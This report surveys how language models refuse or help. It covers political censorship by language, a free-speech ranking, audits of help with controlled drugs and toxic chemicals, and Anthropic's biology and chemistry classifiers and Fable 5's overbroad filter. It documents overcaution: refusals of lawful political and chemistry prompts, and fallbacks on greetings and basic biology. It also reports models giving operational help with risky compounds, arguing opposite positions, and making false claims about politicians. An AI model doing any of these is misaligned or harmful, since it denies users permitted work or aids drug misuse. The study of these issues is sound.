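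In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) compared ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They asked about Vladimir Putin's government, the war in Ukraine, Russian opposition figures, and Ukrainian and American politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search offered the answer. The information it withheld generally matched censorship instructions that, according to leaked data from the Russian technology company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities.

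This match doesn't show that Google was following Russian instructions, because a filter meant to keep Bard out of political controversy in Russian could have had the same effect. Either way, Bard withheld information from Russian speakers that the Russian government wanted to suppress. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about Putin's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Urman and Makhortykh later found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

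Language can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Tang describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers trace such differences to training text that governments have already shaped, and found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' output.

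### A ranking that counts refusals against a model

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked eight models by what it calls their "free-speech culture". In August and September 2025, it gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. The topics included whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatened democracy and whether Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro should be in jail. In 24 prompts, the researchers asked for the arguments behind a position, and in 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

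| Model | Overall score | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58% | 91% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 58% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 46% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 32% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 22% | 53% |

The two columns differ because the prompts accounted for only 16 of the 66 available points. The rest depended on factors such as a company's written rules, openness about training and support for different languages. DeepSeek answered as many prompts as GPT-5 and more than Claude, but finished second to last overall. The second column is the better guide to which chatbots will discuss politics.

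All the American models and Mistral answered every request for arguments. Only DeepSeek and Qwen refused any, and all their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, including Taiwan, the Tiananmen massacre and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. This agrees with Pan and Xu's results and extends them to newer models.

Refusals had also declined since the think tank's first test, in February 2024. Then, most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts and would often argue only one side of an issue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. By 2025, the share of prompts answered had risen from 36% to 73% for Anthropic's model, from 46% to 91% for Google's and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI's. The 2025 test used more prompts, so these figures may not measure the change exactly, but that difference probably doesn't explain gains as large as Anthropic's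 and Google's.

Each refusal lowered a model's score by about a quarter of a point, whatever the reason. The think tank counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, and as an answer if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments. It did not score accuracy, so a Facebook post blaming Ukraine for Russia's invasion would have earned full credit even if it contained invented facts. A response explaining why the claim was wrong could have counted as a refusal. The test also lacked the harmful prompts that over-refusal tests such as XSTest include for comparison.

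The points for written rules are open to a similar objection. xAI earned 11 of 16, the most of any company, apparently in part because it had no rules on hate speech or disinformation for the researchers to criticize. Someone who thinks a chatbot should refuse to write political falsehoods could reasonably see some of the higher scores as signs of worse policy.

*Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025) counted refusals separately from answers that argued the opposite side from the one requested. The researchers generated questions from news headlines, then asked models to write social media posts arguing "yes" and "no" to each. No model refused outright. But on 19 issues, when asked for a post arguing "no", both GPT and DeepSeek wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. The opposite happened in 11% of GPT's posts and 13% of DeepSeek's. GPT often wouldn't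 argue against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted writing that China was destabilizing the Middle East.

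## An audit of 22 models on controlled drugs and toxic chemicals

In an early 2025 test mostly about controlled drugs, Claude was the strictest of four models. In June 2026, three newer Claude models were among the most lenient of 22 when researchers asked for practical help with drugs and other risky compounds. Anthropic may have relaxed its models in between, but the two tests also used different kinds of questions.

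### Tests from 2024 and 2025

In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) set out to measure how often models refuse scientific questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses, partly because an Anthropic model would not discuss chemical methods of recycling plastic. Of the 512 prompts they wrote, 86% concerned controlled substances (including medicines), 9% chemicals useful for recycling plastic, and 5% hazardous industrial substances.

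Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of all the prompts, Grok-2 20% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%. A Mistral model tried to answer every prompt. When a prompt asked how to make a designer drug, all the models except Mistral's refused. Only Claude refused to discuss how to make fentanyl a safer or more effective medicine, and it gave a helpline number instead. Grok-2 was the only model to decline a question about the industrial uses of a steroid, because people might abuse the drug.

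Noever and McKee counted refusals without deciding which requests should be refused. Claude's 73% refusal rate therefore mixes sensible refusals with over-refusals, and Mistral's rate of zero could reflect either openness or a lack of safeguards. For the three examples above, Noever and McKee also found published research that was more detailed than the chatbots' answers, so refusing those requests withheld little from anyone who could use a search engine.

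In *ChemSafetyBench*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested models' knowledge of dangerous chemicals and which requests they would refuse. They collected about 1,700 substances, mostly from official lists such as the US Controlled Substances Act, European chemical restrictions and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, about each substance's hazards, whether particular uses were acceptable, and how to make it.

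On the first two tasks, which required a choice between two answers, the models did little better than random guessing. Someone who is wrongly told that a pesticide isn't poisonous may be hurt, so a wrong answer about chemistry can be as dangerous as one about voting. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few specialized chemical names. GPT-4o did better when they let it search the web. All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

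*SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, most of them from 2025, on 3,000 harmful prompts in six scientific fields. The 500 chemistry prompts concern explosives and highly flammable materials, and the pharmacology prompts include requests to make controlled drugs. GPT-5 judged whether each response, including its own, broke a detailed safety policy.

Most models did worse on pharmacology than on chemistry. GPT-5 broke the policy in 42% of its pharmacology responses and 12% of its chemistry responses. The figures were 63% and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% and 83% for DeepSeek-R1, and 29% and 13% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall violation rate of any model, 11%, when it reasoned before answering, but its rate was 24% when it did not.

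Every prompt was harmful, so the benchmark cannot show whether Claude was good at recognizing danger or simply refused more of everything.

### How the 2026 audit worked

In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models about 100 "risk-group" compounds from June 24 to 28, 2026. These compounds were taken from databases and official lists of medicines, controlled drugs and toxic chemicals. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about 200 reference compounds from Tox21, a US toxicity-testing programme. Each reference compound had been through at least six laboratory tests and shown no activity in any of them, which makes it probably harmless but doesn't prove it.

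Half of the reference compounds resembled something in the researchers' larger collection of risky compounds, and half did not. To measure resemblance, they compared the structural features of two molecules, A and B, using the Tanimoto coefficient:

$$T = \frac{\text{features that A and B share}}{\text{features found in A, B or both}}$$

Two molecules that share 20 of 50 features score 0.4. Each of the 100 "near" compounds had a highest score between 0.4 and 0.7, and each of the 100 "far" compounds scored below 0.3. A model that reacts to how dangerous a molecule looks should refuse more often for the near group.

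Each model received four separate requests about each compound, each in a new conversation:

- identify the compound;
- describe what it does;
- help to make, prepare or obtain it;
- suggest a compound with a different structure that would probably have the same effect.

The third request is for operational assistance, meaning practical help with making, preparing or obtaining a substance. Across the four requests, the models gave 8,800 responses about risk-group compounds and 17,600 about reference compounds.

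The researchers labelled the responses by hand. They counted a response as operational assistance if it gave substantive help, even partial help. They recorded explicit refusals separately, so a response that declined and then helped counted as both, and an empty response counted as neither.

### Who helped and who refused

On average, the models gave operational assistance for 74.8% of the risk-group compounds, compared with 90.5% of the reference compounds. They explicitly refused 22.1% of the risk group and 6.1% of the reference group.

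The models varied greatly around the average. The table shows results for 14 of the 22, from least to most willing to help with risk-group compounds.

| Model | Helped, risk group | Helped, reference | Refused, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 10% | 93.5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 15% | 89% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 29% | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 34% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
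| MiMo v2.5 (Xiaomi) | 51% | 79% | 21% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 52% | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 59% | 74.5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 87% | 96% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 96% | 97.5% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | 99% | 98.5% | 0% |
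| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 98% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 mini helped with few risky compounds, but it also refused more than half of the requests about reference compounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped with even fewer risky compounds and refused requests about only two of the 200 reference compounds. As RefusalBench showed for protein design, a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model refuses the right requests. Gemini's result also shows that a model can be strict about risky compounds without refusing many harmless ones, although in OR-Bench, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

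Resemblance to a risky molecule made little difference to how the models responded. They helped with 91.7% of the near compounds and 89.3% of the far ones, and refused the near ones slightly less often. Resemblance therefore doesn't explain GPT-5.4 mini's refusals.

### Why Claude looks strict in one test and lenient in another

The researchers recorded no explicit refusals from the three Claude models across the 600 requests about making or obtaining a reference compound. This is surprising because Anthropic puts strict filters on biology questions and names chemical weapons and their precursors in its rules. In Jordan's test, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts.

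The wording of the requests could explain this. OR-Bench's prompts sound harmful, and Jiang and colleagues built many of theirs from templates about bombs, physical harm and other openly dangerous aims. In the audit, the researchers asked parallel questions about risky and harmless compounds, so their wording was probably much more neutral. If Claude responds mainly to signs of bad intent, it would refuse the prompts from OR-Bench and Jiang and colleagues but answer those in the audit. Gemini's responses seem to have depended more on the substance itself.

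This explanation is hard to check because Shao and colleagues withheld the questions that asked for operational assistance, along with the answers, to avoid spreading dangerous instructions.

The models' settings could also have contributed. Shao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. Jiang and colleagues report that they couldn't set a temperature for Claude when it reasoned before answering. The Claude models in the audit may therefore have answered without the extra reasoning that more than halved Claude Sonnet 4's rate of violations on SOSBench. But even without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 broke the policy in only 36% of its pharmacology responses, so the lack of reasoning can hardly be the whole explanation.

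Misidentified models are unlikely to be the cause. The researchers accessed six of the 22 models through names such as "claude-haiku-latest" and later worked out the versions from release dates and, for most of the six, prices. Two of the three Claude models were in this group, but the third, Claude Opus 4.8, was not, and it helped with 94% of the risky compounds.

### Help with making a drug and help with designing one

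Even the strictest models rarely refused to suggest a different compound with the same effect. The two Gemini models gave operational assistance for 10% and 15% of the risk-group compounds but fulfilled 95% and 97% of these design requests. GPT-5.5 gave operational assistance for 34% and fulfilled 89% of the design requests. Across all 22 models, the rate for design requests was 93.3%, slightly below the 95.3% for reference compounds.

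Shao and colleagues compare this with a study by de Araujo and colleagues (2026), *Exploring dual-use risks of large language models for new psychoactive substances*, in the International Journal of Drug Policy. New psychoactive substances are recreational drugs that often resemble controlled drugs but may not yet be illegal. According to Shao and colleagues, the earlier study found that models restricted openly illegal requests more than questions about chemical structure. The audit found the same pattern in the Gemini and GPT models, but not in Claude or DeepSeek, which seldom withheld help with either kind of request.

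A developer might have good reason to treat the two requests differently. Medicinal chemists often look for compounds that act like an existing drug but have fewer side effects, and a suggested structure is much further from a usable product than instructions for making one. The audit also counted design requests as fulfilled without showing that the new compounds would work. The researchers only used software to check that each proposed structure was chemically valid.

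New psychoactive substances, however, make this distinction difficult, because people design some of them to fall outside existing drug laws. A model that refuses only when a compound is already illegal will do little about newly designed ones.

### Knowing the law and acting on it

When the researchers asked the models to identify the compounds, 64.9% of the responses about the risk group mentioned that the law regulates the substance, compared with 5.5% of those about the reference compounds. One might expect a model that can identify a substance as controlled to withhold help with making it.

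To test this, Shao and colleagues compared each model's identification of a risk-group compound with its response to the request for operational assistance, across 2,200 pairs. Models helped in 73.2% of the pairs where they had mentioned the compound's legal status (1,045 of 1,428) and 77.8% of those where they had not (601 of 772).

The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 points less help to 8.3 points more. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate restraining effect, no effect, or the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that a mention of legal status in one task is not enough evidence that a model will limit its help in another.

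That is true of the 22 models as a group, but results vary by model. The two Gemini models helped with only 6% of the compounds whose legal status they had mentioned, compared with 37% of the other compounds. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 42% and 74%. Together, the other 19 models helped slightly more often when they had mentioned the law (84%) than when they had not (81%). Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the legal status of 69 compounds and helped with all 69.

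The two requests were in separate conversations, so a model responding to the second had no record of its response to the first. The results therefore don't show a model telling a user that a drug was illegal and then explaining how to make it. They show whether a model uses knowledge that it can show elsewhere. Training can teach a model facts about drug law without teaching it to apply them to a request that doesn't mention the law.

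The models often failed to mention that a substance was a listed precursor. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues asked eight models, most of them different from those in the main audit, about four substances that appear on official lists of precursors. When asked only to identify the substance, the models mentioned that it was a precursor in four of 64 responses. When asked directly whether it was a precursor, they answered yes in 44 of 64, but only seven responses cited a suitable law or list. Some cited the substance's toxicity instead, but a chemical can be toxic without being a listed precursor.

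Four substances are too few for a reliable error rate. But enforcing Anthropic's ban on making precursors, for example, depends partly on whether Claude or a safety classifier recognizes a precursor, and a user who wants to make one has no reason to say that it is a precursor.

### Mostly medicines and drugs

The audit contains almost nothing about chemical weapons. Shao and colleagues describe their subject as controlled drugs and toxic chemicals, but they don't list the 100 risk-group compounds or explain in detail how they chose them. The best available guide to these compounds is the collection they came from.

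Of its 3,344 compounds, 2,961 (88.5%) are medicines or new psychoactive substances. About half come from DrugBank, a database of medicines. Only 31 (0.9%) have a label that refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention, although other labels may cover a few more. A random sample of 100 would contain about one of these. The researchers don't say that they sampled at random, so their sample could contain more, or none.

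The US government placed at least six of the 100 compounds under control after 2016. Nobody outside the project can tell how many of the rest were illegal drugs, prescription medicines or industrial poisons. A figure of 94% or 100% for Claude may therefore show that Anthropic's models were lenient about drugs, which many developers treat as less serious than weapons. It doesn't show that Claude would help someone make a nerve agent.

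"Assistance" can mean partial help with making, preparing or obtaining a compound rather than a full set of instructions, and these kinds of help differ a lot in danger. If some of the compounds were prescription medicines, explaining how a patient can lawfully get one might have counted as assistance. The labels also don't show whether the advice would have worked. ChemSafetyBench's results suggest that older models would often have made mistakes, but the newer models in this audit may well be more reliable.

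The audit doesn't measure uplift, which is how much an answer raises a person's chance of causing harm beyond what other sources already allow. A general description of how a company manufactures a common medicine adds little to what a library has. Detailed help with a rare toxic substance could add much more, but the audit would have counted each answer once.

Shao and colleagues tested all 22 models through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models through a single API. The developers' own apps might have refused more often because they use system prompts and extra filters.

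Developers can also apply safety classifiers to API requests. A blocked request might have returned an empty response, but only 1.2% of responses about risk-group compounds were empty, so such blocks must have been rare. If a classifier returned a written message instead, the researchers could have counted it as an explicit refusal, but they recorded few refusals for the models that helped most.

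These limits affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between models. All 22 models received the same requests about the same compounds through the same reseller, and the audit applied the same rules for what counted as help. The difference between Gemini's 10% and Claude's 100% is far too large to come from borderline labels alone.

### Judging the substance and the action separately

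As a remedy, the researchers propose ChemGuard-MS, the system the paper is named after. It works outside the language model, so it doesn't depend on what the model learned to refuse. The researchers designed it for models connected to laboratory equipment or other chemical tools, which could act directly on a bad answer. It decides whether the tools may run, but does not rewrite what a chatbot tells the user.

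One part of the system checks whether the compound is on a partial list of substances controlled under US federal law, and compares its structure and physical properties with those of known controlled substances. It also predicts how strongly the compound would act on 12 targets in the human body, such as opioid receptors.

A small language model separately sorts the request into one of four classes. A descriptive request asks what a substance is or does, and a protective one asks how to handle it safely or avoid harm. The other two ask for help with making or changing a substance, or with obtaining it. Fixed rules then combine the two assessments:

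- If the request is descriptive or protective, the system allows it, however dangerous the compound.
- If the request is to make, change or obtain a compound and the first part has flagged that compound, the system blocks it.
- If the compound has no flag but the evidence is incomplete, the system holds the request for review.
- If the evidence is complete and there is no flag, the system allows the request.

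These rules would allow a nurse to ask how to protect staff from a toxic chemical but block a request to make it. A system that looked only for the chemical's name would have to treat both requests the same way.

Shao and colleagues tested the system on 82 compounds that the US began controlling after 2016 and 410 reference compounds. They combined each compound with 64 standard requests, half for making, changing or obtaining it and half for description or protection.

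| Request | Compounds | Allowed | Held for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make, change or obtain | 82 controlled | 0% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Make, change or obtain | 410 reference | 74.9% | 21.0% | 4.1% |
| Describe | All 492 | 96.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Protect | All 492 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The system automatically allowed every protective request and no harmful ones. It allowed 98.3% of the descriptive and protective requests combined. The 269 it held or blocked all came from two of the standard requests. One asked for an explanation of the fields in an existing approval form for acquiring a sample, and the other asked for an edit to a factual summary. The small language model apparently mistook words about acquiring or changing something for a request to do it. XSTest checks chatbots for the same kind of error.

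The burden of ChemGuard-MS falls mainly on legitimate chemistry. It held or blocked a quarter of the requests to make, change or obtain a reference compound, while the 22 models in the audit explicitly refused only 6.1% of such requests. The two tests used different requests and mostly different compounds, but a chemist would probably find ChemGuard-MS more obstructive than most of the chatbots. Better records could reduce the delays, most of which came from compounds whose identity or source needed checking.

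The results for harmful requests probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers had seen the wording of the test requests while developing it, although they did not use the exact text for training. The 82 controlled compounds were also easier to catch than new ones would be, because 59 of them were already on the US list that the system consults. The structural comparison and the predictions, which used only information from before 2016, flagged 52 of the 82, or 63%.

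A historical test better shows what happens before a substance is on any list. The researchers took 107 cases in which the US brought a compound under control and judged whether its structure and properties would have raised a flag, using only the controlled substances known at the time. They found that the compound would have been flagged in 57 of the 58 cases where its basic molecular framework was already familiar, but in only 33 of the 49 where it was new. Adding the predictions about targets in the body lowered the total from 90 to 89.

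The rules also treat every description as safe. That works for most questions about medicines and drugs, because information about effects, hazards and legal status helps users more than anyone who wants to break the law. It may work less well for some weapons chemistry, where a detailed enough description can come close to instructions. The test provides little evidence on this because it used recently controlled drugs and reference compounds.

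Shao and colleagues have tested ChemGuard-MS only with simulated tools and plan to test it with real laboratory equipment. Whoever installs it would also have to decide who reviews the requests it holds and how quickly, because a review that takes a week may not be very different from a refusal for a research chemist.

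## The biology and chemistry filters on Claude Fable 5

Shao and colleagues have tested ChemGuard-MS only with simulated tools, but Anthropic has run a comparable check on real conversations since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safety classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a far broader filter that at first caught almost every question about biology.

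### The narrow filter of 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections once a model's abilities pass certain thresholds. The company did not know whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for weapons, but it applied the stricter protections anyway, partly to test and improve them before it needed them.

Anthropic wanted the filter to stop Claude from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a weapon, with help beyond what people could already manage without a language model. Anthropic said it was not trying to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It also warned that the filter might occasionally block legitimate questions. Zhang and colleagues later encountered one such case when Opus 4 would not provide the study plan in synthetic biology.

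Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers first write a list of rules in ordinary language. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. In their example for chemical weapons, the harmless subjects include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmful subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

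A language model then writes sample questions and answers for each subject, and the researchers use them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. The list of harmless subjects is as important as the list of harmful ones, because without it the classifiers block too much harmless content.

A version designed to block information on chemical weapons raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 in every 10,000 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needed less computing and flagged only 0.05% of requests, or 5 in 10,000. That rate comes from a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In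 a shadow deployment, a new system runs in the background and developers record what it would have blocked.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates what the new design achieved, because Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the older design. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The bigger gain was in efficiency, since the final design needed only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older one did.

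These figures count refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so none of them is a false-positive rate. They are also averages over everyone who uses Claude, and most people rarely ask about toxins or pathogens. The new system starts with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this check alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. The filter could therefore block a scientist's requests much more often than 5 times in 10,000.

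### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable public model. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but adds extra classifiers. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it).

When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. In its launch post, Anthropic called this fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and promised to tell users whenever it happened.

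Anthropic gave two reasons for making the filters cover much more of biology and chemistry than before. It worried that well-funded groups might use its models for highly risky biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence, it described a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

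That test covered biology, and the post gave no comparable result for chemistry. Anthropic still put the two subjects in one category and made Fable 5 fall back "on most requests related to biology and chemistry".

According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported this figure correctly, but some other reports got it wrong. The technology site Silicon Canals quoted Anthropic as saying that the classifiers triggered in more than 95% of sessions, which is roughly the share that involved no fallback.

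The 5% figure covers all the classifiers together and all users, including the many who use Claude mainly for programming. If few sessions touch on biology, a filter can flag nearly all of those sessions and still stay below 5%. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were harmless. The Register, a technology news site, asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer.

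### What the filter caught

The filter was meant for requests such as help with producing a nerve agent or turning anthrax into a weapon. Within a day of the launch, people were reporting that it also caught ordinary questions. According to Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 handed over questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. It did the same with the school biology question "What are mitochondria". In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic did not aim to block even the formula of a nerve agent.

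Claburn (2026) collected further complaints for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered the filter. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported a fallback at the start of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello".

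Famulare noted that Claude had not yet read any of his files or used any tools. The cause is not public, but the classifier may have read something other than the greeting, such as stored notes about his work. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cybersecurity checks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, cover everything the model reads, including its memory. If Fable 5's biology check worked the same way, a disease researcher could have triggered it before asking anything.

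Famulare also called the change of model a "silent switch", which conflicts with Anthropic's promise to notify users. Silicon Canals describes a notification in the Claude.ai app, so notifications may have differed between the app and the programming tool.

For many of these questions, the fallback did little harm, since Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. It did more harm to people who wanted Fable 5 for something else and lost it because of the field they worked in. Claburn lists a request that Anthropic let the model work on lab management software unrelated to research. Because the software was for a lab, someone writing it would have lost the model that was better at programming.

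Anthropic quickly acknowledged the problem, telling The Register on the evening of June 10 that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working on the false positives in biology. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Two days later, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer for a different reason. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. The model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic admitted flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

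### The report about the CDC

A more serious complaint is that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim appears in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The article doesn't name the model, give a date or describe what the researchers asked.

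According to AJMC's *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (2026), hantavirus spread from person to person aboard a cruise ship, the MV Hondius, and three people died. The CDC assigned more than 100 staff to the response and ended it on June 24, nearly two months after the outbreak. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was unavailable from June 12, so for most of that time CDC staff could only have been using earlier versions of Claude.

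Those versions did block some questions about hantavirus. In a May post titled *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell, a user of the forum Hacker News, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a vaccine against the virus. The app paused the chat and offered to continue it with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. It did not block questions about the virus itself. Another user got the same message from Claude Sonnet 4.6 after asking for a forecast of how the disease might spread in the US.

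These posts make the CDC story plausible, since forecasting outbreaks is ordinary work at a public health agency, but they don't confirm that it happened to CDC staff. If it did, the most likely cause is one of the narrower filters Anthropic used before Fable 5, which would mean that even those interfered with public health work.

### Why an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people

When very few people misuse a system, most of the requests that even an excellent filter flags will be harmless, so complaints like these don't by themselves show that Anthropic built a poor classifier.

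Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, people send Claude a million questions about biology and chemistry, and 100 of them come from someone trying to make a weapon. Suppose also that the filter catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter flags 10,098 requests, and 99 of them are dangerous, which is about one in 102. The other 101 come from students, patients, nurses and scientists. In general, if *p* is the share of all requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is

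$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Because *p* is tiny, *f* has to be tiny too before the result improves much. If the developer cut the false positives in this example by 85%, the filter would still flag about 1,500 harmless requests, and only one flagged request in 16 would be dangerous. For half of the flagged requests to be dangerous, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,000.

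A second check can lower *f*. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first check that used little computing passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two together flagged only 0.05%. The first check can raise false alarms often because each one only uses some extra computing, which the user never notices.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the real figures for Fable 5, since the share of dangerous requests is unknown. In September, the company published a 154-page report on misuse that included five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These cases show that the danger is real, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic may have detected others that it didn't describe and cannot count the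 ones it missed.

The people in these cases were researchers, which makes filtering harder. The hypothetical 99% figure is based on the assumption that dangerous requests look dangerous. If the people who send them write like ordinary scientists, the filter will either miss more of these requests or have to flag more scientists.

### Anthropic's defence and the August revision

Anthropic defended the filters partly on the grounds that dangerous work is hard to tell from legitimate research. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argued that malicious people could misuse the same abilities that make AI promising for scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) gave examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic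 components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present dangerous work as research of this kind.

The company had knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It considered this worthwhile because misuse could be catastrophic, and because refining the filter first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

This is a fairly good argument for the launch. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 on June 9 was no worse off than the day before, and users in other fields gained a better model. The argument is weaker for people like Famulare, who lost the new model for all their work, and it weakens the longer a broad filter stays in place. Anthropic had also advertised what biologists were missing, reporting in its launch post that Mythos 5, without the biology filter, had made parts of drug design about ten times faster.

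On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. By this time Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry and does not apply the same fallback to it.

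The revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing across its products. The figure counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones were mistakes. It is also an average, and common everyday questions probably account for much of the reduction. Anthropic expected the improvement mainly for people asking about lab results and symptoms or learning biology for a course, and it promised doctors and nurses more help with clinical work.

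Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it planned to let vetted scientists past the filter. It also kept what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

The revision therefore mostly removed the errors that had mattered least to users. A patient asking about a blood test would have got a good answer from Opus 5. Toxicologists, who are much more likely to need the stronger model, saw little change.

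### Chemistry and the later versions

Anthropic announced no change to the chemistry filter in August. Its announcement is about biology, but two of the subjects it lists as still blocked, toxicology and molecular design, are largely chemistry. Someone asking Fable 5 how a class of industrial poisons affects the body could have gotten the same fallback in September as in June. Biology and chemistry shared a category at launch, so the retraining may also have let through more simple chemistry questions, but Anthropic has published no figure for them.

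Two more versions followed that autumn. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with adjusted safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These still produced false positives, at least outside biology, blocking nearly all of the model's attempts at the EnigmaForge puzzles.

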